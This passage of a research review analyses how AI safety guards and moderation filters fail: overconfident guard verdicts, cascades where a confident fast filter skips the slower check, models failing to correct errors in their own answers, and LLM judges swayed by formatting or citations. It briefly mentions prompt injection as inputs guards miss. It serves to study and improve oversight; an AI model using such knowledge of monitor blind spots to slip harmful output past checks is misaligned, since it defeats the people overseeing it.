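| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.139 | 20.5 | 8.4 | 20 |
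| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.322 | 25.5 | 12.0 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.030 | 0.730 | 46.4 | 33.2 | 36 |

Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of the ranking because it ran at mixed numerical precision. Among the other five models, calibration error on all items ranged from 0.127 for OLMo to 0.368 for Llama.

Llama's calibration error was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, a difference that its overall figure doesn't show. Llama flagged nearly everything with high confidence. Those flags were usually right for harmful items and usually wrong for harmless ones, so its confidence matched its accuracy only on the harmful items.

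OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models, but it also missed the largest share of harmful items, 54%. This is possible because calibration error compares accuracy with confidence, and OLMo was less confident than the others. Its accuracy was 68% and its average confidence can't have been above about 81%.

The calibration errors on harmful and harmless items also partly cancelled out. Suppose a filter gives 100 verdicts at a confidence of 0.80, half of them on harmful items. If it is right about all 50 harmless items and 30 of the harmful ones, its accuracy is 0.80 and its overall calibration error is zero, even though it missed 40% of the harmful items. It was underconfident on harmless items and overconfident on harmful ones. Something similar must have happened with OLMo, because the average of its errors on the two classes is about 0.19, well above the 0.127 for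 all items together. The problem would be even harder to see in live traffic than in this balanced test, because when harmful items are rare, the overall figure depends almost entirely on harmless ones.

Hu also tested the standard fix, temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each verdict by a number, *T*, fitted on separate data. The best *T* was above 1 for all six models, so all were overconfident. It ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. With *T* = 2.7, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.85, and with *T* = 9 it becomes 0.62. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

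Temperature scaling doesn't change any verdict, or the order of the verdicts from most to least confident. An operator who sends the least confident half to human reviewers would therefore send the same items before and after scaling. For OLMo, the reviewers would never see 38% of the errors, the worst result in the table. The models' own ratings of their confidence were better calibrated than the option probabilities for all six models, but worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones.

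### Why verdicts cluster near certainty

Training method affects whether a moderator's confidence is useful. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen3 models in two ways on 500 examples from a moderation dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to output the correct label directly. In reinforcement learning, they wrote out their reasoning first and received a reward if the final label was correct.

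On the rest of the dataset, reinforcement learning gave slightly higher accuracy than supervised fine-tuning (88% to 89%, compared with 84% to 88%), but its calibration error was also higher (0.107 to 0.122, compared with 0.035 to 0.053). After reinforcement learning, nearly all the confidence scores were close to 1, whether the verdict was right or wrong.

To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the models before this training. On the moderation data, between 95% and almost 100% of the responses gave the final label a probability above 0.99, so reinforcement learning had almost no moderately confident responses to reward. The researchers then replaced the reasoning for one item with reasoning from an item that had received the opposite label. The label flipped in 92% to 100% of moderation cases, and the new label again had a probability close to 1. The label's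 probability therefore reflects what the written reasoning concluded, and gives little information about whether that conclusion is correct.

Extreme confidence scores are a serious drawback of guards that reason before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, so an operator can hardly adjust the threshold. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall. A guard trained to output only labels had a calibration error of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015.

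Developers can partly fix this overconfidence during training. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the model to divide its probability evenly between the labels when its verdict was wrong. This lowered calibration error on the moderation data to between 0.071 and 0.087, with little change in accuracy.

### Scoring the text under each label

Guards that don't reason can also jump to near certainty. Lek and colleagues showed prompts to several guards a tenth at a time and found that their scores often jumped when a suspicious phrase appeared. They blame the training objective, because a guard that only has to predict the label can learn to rely on a few telling fragments and ignore the rest of the text.

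Their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, works the other way around, by testing which label better explains the text. It is based on a masked diffusion model, a language model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. To check an answer, the software hides some of its words and measures how well the model predicts them when told that the answer is unsafe. It then does the same with the label "safe". The score is the difference:

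*s* = log *p*(answer | request, unsafe) − log *p*(answer | request, safe)

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

If the words are equally likely under both labels, *s* is 0 and the probability of "unsafe" is 0.5. If they are twice as likely under "unsafe", that probability rises to 0.67. This method, called class-conditional scoring, is meant to make the verdict depend on the whole text. In the harmless request "how to kill a mosquito", the opening fits the label "unsafe", but the last word should fit "safe" much better.

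Lek and colleagues' comparison of LLaDA-Guard with 12 other guards suggests that a guard can be among the best at classification and still have unreliable confidence. On six test sets with both harmful and harmless items, LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1, 84.9, just ahead of WildGuard at 84.8. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 82.8, though it was the best at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. The differences in calibration were larger. With a seventh test set of only harmless prompts included, average calibration error was 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard, 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard also had a much higher overconfident error rate than LLaDA-Guard.

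The evidence that class-conditional scoring fixes the problem is weaker. Lek and colleagues were evaluating their own system, and it had the lowest calibration error on only one of the seven sets. Its average is good because it avoided the very large errors that each of the other guards made on at least one set. More than half of its lead over WildGuard comes from the seventh set, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous.

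The researchers also had LLaDA-Guard predict the label directly, and its F1 fell on all five test sets. But they had trained it for class-conditional scoring, so this comparison favours their method. They don't report calibration for the direct version, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scoring method rather than the underlying model or its training data. The method is also slower, because by default the software scores the text three times under each label, while an ordinary guard needs a single pass.

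### When high confidence prevents a second check

Whatever causes a confident error, a system that relies on confidence will not recheck it. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives a formula for the accuracy of such a system:

*A* = *A*₁ + *e* × Δ

*A*₁ is the fast filter's accuracy, *e* is the share of cases it sends to the slower check, and Δ is how much more accurate the slower check is on those cases. In the earlier example, a perfect slower check gives an overall accuracy of 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.91. The slower check's accuracy on the other 900 cases isn't in the formula because those cases never reach it.

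The arrangement can work well if the fast filter makes few errors when it is confident. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Google DeepMind that screens requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe on the answering model's internal states passes requests with very low scores and blocks those with very high ones. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges the rest, about 8% of the total. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. It can beat Gemini only if the probe is more accurate than Gemini on the requests the probe decides itself, so the probe's high confidence seems to have been a good guide to its accuracy here. The researchers warn, however, that probes can fail when real traffic differs from their training data.

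Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, provides a less favourable case. This system also screens requests, in this case Chinese questions about law and compliance. A fast classifier based on word frequencies judges each request, and a small neural network judges those on which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Chen varied only the threshold on the same 635 requests. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages:

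| Confidence needed to skip the slower model | Requests sent to the slower model (%) | Violations passed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (slower model never runs) | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 8.3 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 33.7 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 61.3 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.00 (slower model always runs) | 100 | 6 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the system sent about 53 requests to the slower model and caught only one more violation than the fast classifier alone. If the slower model had judged every request, six violations would have passed instead of 11. The slower model would therefore have stopped at least five violations that the fast classifier passed with a confidence of 0.70 or more.

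Chen chose 0.70 for the live system, which made only one error on a separate sample of 130 requests. That sample is too small to show that the problem was gone. The exact counts are also uncertain, because elsewhere Chen reports a lower accuracy for the fast classifier on the same 635 requests.

Sending more cases near the threshold to the next stage does not always help. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), tripling the range of scores that counted as uncertain changed F1 by only a few thousandths on most test sets. Either few of the remaining errors were in the added range, or the next stage was no better at judging those cases.

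### Override or miss

For the fast filter itself, confidently labelling a harmful answer "safe" is a miss. Its confidence is part of the same mistaken judgment, and lowering it from 0.95 to 0.60 would still leave the answer mislabelled if the verdict didn't change.

The failure may be an override, meaning that the slower check would have blocked the answer but never ran because the fast filter was confident. The slower check is meant to judge the text, without considering another filter's confidence. Running it on answers that the system accepted without it distinguishes overrides from other failures. If it blocks a harmful answer, the failure was an override, and if it passes the answer, both filters missed the harm. By this test, at least five of the 11 violations that passed at Chen's 0.70 threshold were overrides.

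A failure should count as an override only if the system already had a check that would have run if confidence had been lower. Otherwise almost any failure could count, since an operator could always have installed a better filter.

Suppose all 90 overconfident errors in the earlier example were harmful answers labelled "safe", and the slower check would have blocked 60 of them. Sending more cases to that check could fix those 60 errors, but not the other 30, which both filters get wrong.

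### Finding confident errors

An operator could also choose which verdicts to recheck without relying on the guard's own confidence. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) had a separate model read the text and the guard's verdict, then predict whether the verdict was right. They tested this on each of 13 datasets, using examples only from the other 12. As the separate model, GPT-5.4 identified 57% to 62% of Qwen3Guard's wrong verdicts, depending on the prompting method, and 70% to 73% of those from another guard, Granite Guardian.

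Many of these errors involve inputs that the guards may never have been designed to catch, such as attempts to hijack a model through instructions hidden in a document. The results also varied a great deal between datasets. For Qwen3Guard, only six to eight of the 13 datasets had predictions that were more accurate than trusting every verdict. Running GPT-5.4 on every case also adds the delay that operators wanted to avoid. A much smaller network that worked from a numerical summary of the text found only 29% to 49% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the guard.

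Rechecking a random sample of confident verdicts is a precaution that takes less work. In the example with 1,000 verdicts, a careful review of 100 of the 900 confident ones would find about ten errors, whereas their stated confidence of 0.95 implies about five. Running the slower check on the same sample would show how many of those errors it catches.

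## Why a model seldom corrects an answer it has begun

A model that corrects itself, unlike a guard model, is often still writing the answer it is checking. The words already in the answer influence what it writes next, so an early mistake can make the model less likely to correct it.

### How an early error becomes evidence

Because each token depends on the text before it, the probability of a whole answer to the question *q* is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

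*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *q*) = *p*(*x*₁ | *q*) × *p*(*x*₂ | *q*, *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

This formula does not mark any earlier token as doubtful. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 55% and "No" 45%. After "No", it might have a 40% chance of going on to give the factors, 7 and 13. After "Yes", that chance might drop to 1%, because people who have just called a number prime rarely go on to factor it. A slight preference for "Yes" can therefore lead to an answer that argues only for "Yes".

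Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, which is usually useful because it keeps the answer coherent. But the model can't delete what it has written, so it can correct itself only by contradicting its earlier words, and finished prose seldom contains such reversals. Lindsey and colleagues also found that pressure to continue a sentence grammatically can delay a refusal.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) found that once a model had stated something false, its next words often agreed with it, as Tsui recounts in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). Asking models to review their answers afterwards has not reliably fixed such errors. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises two influential papers from 2024. Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could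 make answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field and found no successful self-correction by prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Tyen and colleagues reported in the same year that models could not find a reasoning error but could repair it if told where it was.

### The same error in two places

These results did not explain why the models failed. A model that doesn't correct a mistake may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. Tsui separated these two explanations with a matched test. In one condition, the wrong answer is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other, the software writes the same wrong answer at the start of the model's own turn, and the model continues from there. If the model corrects the error only when it appears in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain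 the failure.

The benchmark has three sets of errors. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", has 286 trivial questions with obviously wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3. GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems, and GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning mistake into each worked solution. PRM800K-SC has 448 problems that are more complex, with mistakes that a language model actually made, though not necessarily the model under test.

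Tsui defines the Self-Correction Blind Spot as the share of a model's corrections that disappear when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − *P*(correct | error in own turn) / *P*(correct | error in user's turn)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The share of its own-turn failures that are overrides is a different figure. Out of 100 errors, the model fails on 72 in its own turn and 20 in the user's, so by Tian and Pearl's bounds, that share is between 72% and 100%.

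Across 14 open models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors from which the models reached the right answer. The last column is calculated from these averages:

| Error set | Error in user's turn (%) | Error in own turn (%) | Own turn, followed by "Wait" (%) | Overrides among own-turn failures, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
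| SCLI5 | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 | 82 |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 | 85 |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 53 |

Recovery rates varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its thinking mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Difficulty can't explain Qwen3-14B's result, because seeing that 1 + 1 isn't 3 requires no multi-step reasoning. Tsui also tested four of the models on logical deduction and on tracking objects as they change places, and found an average blind spot of 62.8%.

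Most commercial services don't let outsiders write the beginning of the model's answer, which limits this kind of test. Tsui could run it on two Anthropic models, both now old. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 did worst on the easiest set, where it corrected 99.7% of errors in the user's turn but 42.7% of those in its own.

### Errors the models made themselves

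Inserted errors are a good place to look for overrides because researchers can put them in problems the model can solve, whereas its natural errors come more often from problems it can't. Showing the model one of its natural errors in someone else's turn may not help, since it would make the same mistake again.

Tsui tested this with errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected in mathematical and factual answers. When a user's message contained a model's own errors, the model caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Across the six tests, the models caught about 74 of 988 errors, or 7.5%.

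The same models had done far better on inserted errors. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the GSM8K-SC errors when they appeared in the user's turn, but only 5.3% to 6.4% of its natural errors. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the inserted errors, but only 4.3% to 9.9% of its natural errors in mathematics and 10.8% of those on factual questions.

About 7.5% of the natural errors were overrides and 92.5% were misses, whereas more than half of the failures with inserted errors were overrides in all three sets. The natural-error figures need no bounds because the model had left every error in that sample uncorrected in its own answer, so the share it caught in the user's turn is also the share of overrides.

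Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on how often the models had the knowledge to catch their errors, because a model may have that knowledge and still fail to correct an error placed in the user's turn, where a differently worded question might bring it out. The rates also depend on how hard the problems are. Leaving out two groups of particularly hard problems from one source raised its rates from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%. Some of the samples are also tiny. The 5.3% for Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions represents about four errors out of 76.

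All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model might have the knowledge to catch more of its own mistakes, which would raise the share of overrides, but it would also make fewer of the mistakes that are easy to catch. The test doesn't show which effect would be larger.

*Cross-Context Review* proposes having a model review its answers in a fresh session. For small models like these, the results on natural errors suggest that such a review would catch about one in 13 of the surviving errors, although the average blind spot of 64.5% could give the impression that it would catch most of them.

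### The label on the text

Tsui's two conditions differ both in who appears to have made the error and in whether the model is starting a new reply. The model starts a new turn after an error in the user's message, but continues an unfinished reply when the error is in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

A look inside two of the models shows that the difference has a physical trace that can be manipulated. Tsui recorded the internal state, *h*, at the last token of each error and averaged the difference between the conditions:

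*d* = average of (*h* with error in own turn − *h* with error in user's turn)

Subtracting a multiple of *d* while the model processes an error in its own turn should make the model treat it more like a user's error. On GSM8K-SC, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 19.0% to 60.8%. Random changes of the same size barely changed these rates. The direction also worked on other error sets, so it isn't specific to one type of problem. But neither model corrected its own errors as often as it corrected errors in the user's turn, and subtracting too much could lose some of the gain. On the trivial questions, Llama's correction rate rose from 13.6% to 48.6%, then fell to 27.3% at the strongest setting.

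In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) placed a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and told the model to audit that reasoning. In some conditions, they also added a copy of the claim labelled as a user message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. They measured how often the model explicitly called the claim wrong. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one label produced a significant increase, and the increases ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points.

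To test whether repeating the claim worked just by pointing to the error, the researchers also put a copy inside the model's own reasoning, which raised the rate by only 6.7 points. In Qwen2.5-72B, a copy in plain brackets without a label raised the rate from 16.7% to 33.3%, and a copy presented as a stored memory raised it to 70%. So some of the effect comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and some from the label.

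The models' final answers, however, did not improve significantly. The models often reached the right result without mentioning the wrong claim, which Chen and colleagues scored as a failure to correct. That scoring fairly measures whether a person reading the reasoning would learn about the error, but it overstates the problem for an output filter, because a wrong intermediate step doesn't harm the answer if the model drops it without comment. The study used 30 tasks in each setting, all of them tasks on which the model had failed to flag the claim when not told to audit, so its percentages don't describe ordinary use.

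### Training data and the word "Wait"

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People who write these examples submit polished answers that leave out their mistakes. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm", in five ordinary training datasets. The median example had none, and 95% had at most one. In two datasets generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words per example.

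To test the explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model corrected 36.3% of the GSM8K-SC errors when they appeared in its own turn, up from 1.9%. The blind-spot measure slightly overstates this improvement, because it also falls when the model gets worse at correcting the user's errors. That rate dropped from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K-SC. Measured against the original 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would be 44% instead of 35%.

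Adding one word worked even better than training. When Tsui appended "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Here the earlier text makes correction more likely, since an objection is a likely continuation after "Wait". The word barely moved the models' internal state along *d*, so it seems to work through a different mechanism than changing the label does.

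Chen and colleagues argue that a message's label matters more than the word "Wait". In their tests, a user message containing only the wrong claim did about as well as one that put "Wait" before the claim, and often better. This is compatible with Tsui's result, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own text, where it can break off a line of argument, whereas Chen and colleagues put it in the user's message, where the model already has a reason to respond critically.

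The larger limitation is that every answer in Tsui's benchmark is wrong. A model that changed its answer after every "Wait" would score well on it but would also change many correct answers to wrong ones. In signal-detection terms, the 89.3% reflects an improvement in hits (wrong answers corrected), but the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms (correct answers changed). The earlier finding that self-correction can lower accuracy is a reason to measure false alarms before adding "Wait" to every answer.

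### The spectral account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. For each step *t*, a matrix *J*ₜ describes how a small change in one state alters the next. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over *T* steps:

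*F* = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*ₜ, up to *t* = *T*

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If a matrix acts on a disturbance again and again, the disturbance dies out when ρ is below 1 and can grow when ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers a correction if and only if its relative effect on the internal state, κ, is large enough:

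κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The reported estimates fit the main claim. Two models with ordinary training had ρ of 1.31 and 1.22 and blind spots above 60%, while two reasoning models had ρ of 0.81 and 0.74 and blind spots below 10%.

Petrova and Vejsiu's rule for "Wait" contradicts the rest of their theory. At ρ = 1.31, the threshold is −0.13, so any word would pass it. They concede that the threshold is meaningless when ρ ≥ 1 and state that training must first bring ρ down. But they place the blind spot at ρ ≥ 1, and Tsui's "Wait" worked without training. They explain Tsui's result using ρ = 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below their estimate of 0.243 for "Wait". But their theorem predicts no blind spot at 0.95, so "Wait" would have nothing to fix. In their proof, they also derive the condition that κ must be *below* the threshold, then reverse it without a convincing reason.

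The main theorem depends on an assumption that doesn't match the experiment. The proof treats a model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state and a user's error as text in the prompt. In Tsui's benchmark, both errors are text that the software inserted. Even in normal use, a token the model has just written goes back into it as text. The theory has no term for the label that marks text as the model's or the user's, although changing that label changes how the model responds.

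The mathematics also has a gap, because the spectral radius describes what happens when the same matrix acts many times, but *F* acts only once over the course of an answer. A matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, yet applying it once makes the disturbance (0, 1) about ten times longer. Even if the disturbance faded, that wouldn't guarantee a correction, because the wrong words would still be in the text.

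Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% for their four text models before any intervention, but their measurements for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. Tsui's average for 14 models is also 64.5%. A link between ρ and the blind spot may still be real, but the models with low ρ also had different training, so the comparison wouldn't show that ρ was the cause.

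### Whether reflection changes the answer

Reasoning models learn from text full of corrections, and Tsui found that they have little or no blind spot. A version of Llama 70B trained on 600,000 examples from a reasoning model corrected 91.6% of GSM8K-SC errors in its own turn and 88.9% in the user's. These errors were again inserted, but several studies have looked at how reasoning models treat answers they reach themselves.

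Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 mathematical solutions from each of eight reasoning models. They used another language model to find each point where a solution reached a possible answer, and counted the text between consecutive points as a reflection. Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one, and in most cases under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

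The 90% figure understates how useful reflection is, since a model that is already right has nothing to correct. If reflection raises accuracy from 80% on the first answer to 82% on the final one, it has removed a net tenth of the errors. That is still a weak filter for the computation it uses. Kang and colleagues found that stopping reflection early cut tokens by 24.5% and accuracy by no more than 2.9%. A time limit that removes only this late checking would therefore cause few overrides, much as Ri and colleagues found for refusals.

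Kang and colleagues also trained two models on solutions with different amounts of reflection. Increasing the number of possible answers per solution from one to six raised final accuracy by about four points, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and reflection contributed only 0.3 points. Tsui's training experiment, by contrast, greatly improved correction. Together, the results suggest that examples of correction can teach a model to reject an inserted error without teaching it to fix many of its own.

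Sometimes a model abandons its approach partway through, often with a phrase like "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) looked for such shifts in over a million solutions by three small models, which they were training on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Only about 6.3% of the solutions contained one, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. A model is more likely to change course on a problem that is going badly, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean changing course does harm.

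Prompting a shift gave better results. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro had the models answer again after a sentence telling them to reconsider, and compared the effect at different levels of uncertainty, measured by how evenly a model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Reconsidering helped when uncertainty was high, with a gain of 8.41 percentage points on a standard mathematics test. Some of that gain may come simply from having a second attempt. Rechecking only uncertain answers would still let confident errors through, as a confidence gate does.

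More recent models still correct few of their errors on hard puzzles. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *AhaPro*, gave 11 models 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the placement of characters stand for a word or phrase. Such puzzles often require dropping a first interpretation. The table covers six of the models and only the solutions with both an identifiable first answer and a final one:

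| Model | First answer right (%) | Wrong first answers corrected (%) | Right first answers spoiled (%) | Final answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0 | 22.8 | 5.9 | 58.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 52.5 | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55.3 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 85.6 | 15.8 | 1.8 | 86.4 |

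Correction rates ranged from 3.1% to 22.8% across all 11 models. The figures for OpenAI's models need particular caution because corrections could have happened in reasoning that outsiders can't see. GPT-5.6 Sol's visible reasoning averaged only about 105 characters per puzzle, compared with 19,000 for Kimi K3.

On these puzzles, stronger models tended to correct a larger share of their own errors. The three models that got at least half of their first answers right corrected 12% to 23% of their errors, while seven of the other eight corrected fewer than 10%. This pattern does not fit Yin Li's claim, reported in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct a larger share because stronger models' errors are deeper.

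Many failures came after a model had noticed that something was wrong, so better error detection alone would not have prevented them. When a model pointed out a conflict between its answer and the clues, it made no useful revision afterwards in 33% to 67% of solutions, depending on the model. Models also dropped better interpretations after finding them. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 of the 1,084 improvements it found.

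Guo and colleagues also removed the earlier reasoning once a model had noticed a conflict, which is close to a matched test on the model's own errors. The models became significantly less likely to keep their wrong answer, so the earlier text had been making them more likely to keep it. But the share of puzzles they solved rose only modestly. As with Tsui's natural errors, removing that influence seldom led the model to the right answer.

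## Fluent wrong answers in front of a second model

A second model that reads a finished answer doesn't have to continue it, so it isn't committed to the answer's early mistakes. An operator might therefore have an LLM judge grade each answer and release only those with a good grade. But the judge has only the text, and a well-written wrong answer can look much like a good one.

Preferring polished text when the content is equal is different from accepting a false answer because it is polished. If two answers give the same correct date, a judge model that favours the neater one does no harm as a filter, because both should pass. Fluency causes an override only when the judge passes a polished false answer that it would have stopped in plainer words.

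### What makes an answer read well

Suppose a model writes that diplomats signed the Peace of Westphalia in 1658, ten years after the actual date. The sentence could be smooth or clumsy, which is a difference in fluency. The model could also repeat the claim in three more sentences (length), put the date in bold under a heading (formatting), cite a history book (authority), or say there is no doubt about it (stated confidence). A second model judging the answer might be affected by one of these features and not the others.

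Researchers name these features inconsistently, so it is easy to cite an experiment on one as evidence about another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses "style bias" to mean a preference for text in markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "rich content" bias that covers both good writing and unnecessary detail. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares answers in different languages, such as English and Swahili.

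A full test of fluency needs four versions of each answer: true and plain, true and polished, false and plain, and false and polished. Comparing the judge's verdicts on the true and false versions shows whether polish makes it worse at spotting errors or just more lenient.

### The same content in markdown and in prose

Soumik tested five judges between April and June 2025. For each of 50 questions, a language model wrote the same content once in markdown and once in plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either version or call a tie. Since the content was the same, the right verdict was always a tie. The score is

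*b* = *P*(judge prefers markdown) − *P*(judge prefers prose)

The score runs from −1, when the judge always chooses prose, to +1, when it always chooses markdown. A score of +0.76 could mean the judge chose markdown 88% of the time and prose 12%, or that it chose markdown 76% of the time and called the rest ties. It doesn't mean that 76% of the judge's verdicts on real answers are wrong.

The table also gives the results for length. In those pairs, one answer was padded with detail that added no new facts, and a positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer.

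| Judge | Markdown over prose | Chose markdown, 30 pairs that people also judged (%) | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53 | −0.04 |

Formatting and length have separate effects. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured markdown but slightly disfavoured padding, while Llama favoured both about equally. All five judges could also recognise useful length, and chose a complete good answer over a cut-off version of it in 88% to 100% of cases.

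A preference for markdown isn't a bias if markdown is easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in each of 30 pairs, with the pairs and versions in random order. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, which would be +0.14 on the same scale, and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than Soumik and the volunteer did. With only two people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, but that can't account for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%. The gap for Llama is less certain because its score on these 30 pairs is +0.70, well above its +0.40 on the full set.

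The preference also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics, but their preference scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0, respectively. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may help readers of technical answers, in which case part of the preference is reasonable.

These results don't show that a judge would accept a worse answer because of its formatting. Soumik also used 200 items from LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. With a minimal prompt, the judges chose the better answer in 66.5% to 83.5% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for markdown, scored highest on LLMBar, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was second on both measures. GPT-4o had almost no preference for markdown but chose the better answer only 73.4% of the time. With only five judges,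 the pattern may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a judge's preference for markdown is a poor guide to how often it chooses a worse answer with superficial appeal.

LLMBar can't show how many of the wrong choices were caused by the worse answer's appeal, because it has no plainly worded version of that answer. A judge that picked the appealing version might have picked the plain one too.

### Changing one cue and counting changed verdicts

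CALM, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues (2025), comes closer to a matched test. For each item, the judge picks between two answers to a question, one of which is known to be better. The researchers then change a single cue, for example by adding a made-up citation to the worse answer, and ask again to see whether the judge changes its verdict.

In October 2026, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, applied this method to seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model, such as Jev, returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. The researchers sent every original item twice to see how often verdicts changed by chance, and subtracted this from the effect of the cue:

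excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on a plain repeat

If a judge changes 14 of 100 verdicts when the cue appears and 4 when it sees the item again without the cue, the excess is 10 per 100.

Lukassen and colleagues also corrected some weaknesses in CALM's data. The better answer had always come first, so a judge biased towards the first position would have looked accurate. Most of the citations in the released file belonged to other questions, so the team generated new ones. CALM had also put citations only on the worse answer, which makes a judge biased against citations look more accurate than it is. The team instead put them on each answer in turn.

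| Judge | Chose the better answer, no citation (%) | Citation on the worse answer (%) | Citation on the better answer (%) | Broken reasoning overlooked, per 100 beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 75 | 48 | 1 |
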